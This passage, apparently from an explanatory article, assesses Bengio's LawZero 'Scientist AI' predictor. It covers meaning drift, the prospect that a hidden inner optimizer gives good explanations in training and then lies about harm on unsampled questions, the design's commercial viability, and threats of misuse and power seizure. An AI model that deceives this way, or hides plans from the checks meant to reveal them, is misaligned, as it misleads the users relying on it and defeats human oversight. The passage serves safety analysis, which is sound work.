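LawZero's design expresses unobserved causes as ordinary sentences, such as "the company withheld a trial". A user can ask about these directly, and the predictor has been trained to judge similar sentences. Bengio argues that with enough data and computing power, the system may still fail to report something it has learned, but it won't confidently assert a falsehood. This would be enough for a cautious user, who can treat "I don't know" as a reason not to act.

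A formal version of this claim concerns overconfident answers, such as giving the drug a probability above 0.95 of being safe when the posterior is below 0.90. If the network's answers approach the posterior on the questions people ask, the share of such answers shrinks toward zero. Some may remain after any finite amount of training, possibly on important questions.

A subtler failure is that the predictor might gradually shift how it interprets a sentence. Experts are right about most drugs, so it could start to treat "this drug is safe" as "experts would call this drug safe". The two readings agree on nearly all the data but differ when experts are wrong, which is when an independent predictor would be most useful. When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named this kind of drift and said he couldn't completely rule it out.

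Bengio and colleagues expect drift in meaning to be rare because a distorted meaning would have to fit a word's use in measurements, translations, contradictions and claims by many people. They recommend testing for drift with paraphrases and with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask for a fact or an opinion. Such tests could catch many distortions, but they are less useful on questions where people don't know the answer. Bengio and colleagues also admit that a network could hold some beliefs that no sentence expresses.

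### Could a planner arise inside it anyway?

An inner optimizer might give good explanations in training and then lie about harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires the same coordinated pattern of false answers whether they come from an inner optimizer or from ordinary errors, and that this pattern is rare among equally accurate predictors. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so an inner optimizer couldn't record its progress. Its explanations would reveal any plan it didn't hide, and hiding one would require answers that differ from the posterior.

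The lack of memory is an obstacle, but a planner could work out the same plan afresh each time, and the question might include a history of earlier answers. An inner optimizer would also be a shared cause of errors, which makes coordinated errors less rare than the Go example suggests. If a general planner is a compact way to predict well, very accurate predictors may often contain one. Only planners with goals about the world would be dangerous, and nobody has measured how common those are.

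Training penalises false answers about harm, and the design requires a minimum share of training questions to be about harm. But training can cover only a small sample of the possible questions. It would not correct a planner that lied only on questions unlike any in the sample, so the safety case would depend on such planners being rare.

### Can it compete?

A safe predictor reduces the danger from AI only if people use it instead of something more dangerous. In the April 2026 interview, Bengio told Wiblin that his approach could reuse most of the data and techniques behind today's leading models, need not cost more, and might produce more capable systems. Wiblin doubted the last point because, if it were true, companies would have a strong reason to invest. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps companies focused on small improvements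 to their current methods.

That plausibly explains why companies might overlook a good idea, but it isn't evidence that this one works. Publishing the proofs removed the first excuse but didn't show how well the system performs. Finding that out requires training a predictor, which would cost billions of dollars at the scale of the leading models. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview and hoped for hundreds of millions with government support. Critics worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter because the leading models are improving so quickly. Bengio answers that even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe justifies trying several approaches, including ones that may fail.

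The published guarantee is also for a predictor, and most customers want agents. If Bengio's extension of the mathematics to agents works, it would remove much of the commercial objection.

Even if a Scientist AI were competitive, someone could still build a different kind of AI. Bengio told Wiblin that a person who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the safety check or tell a system to fend for itself. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is more likely than people losing control of it by accident, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent the accident. He therefore wants a group of countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate others.
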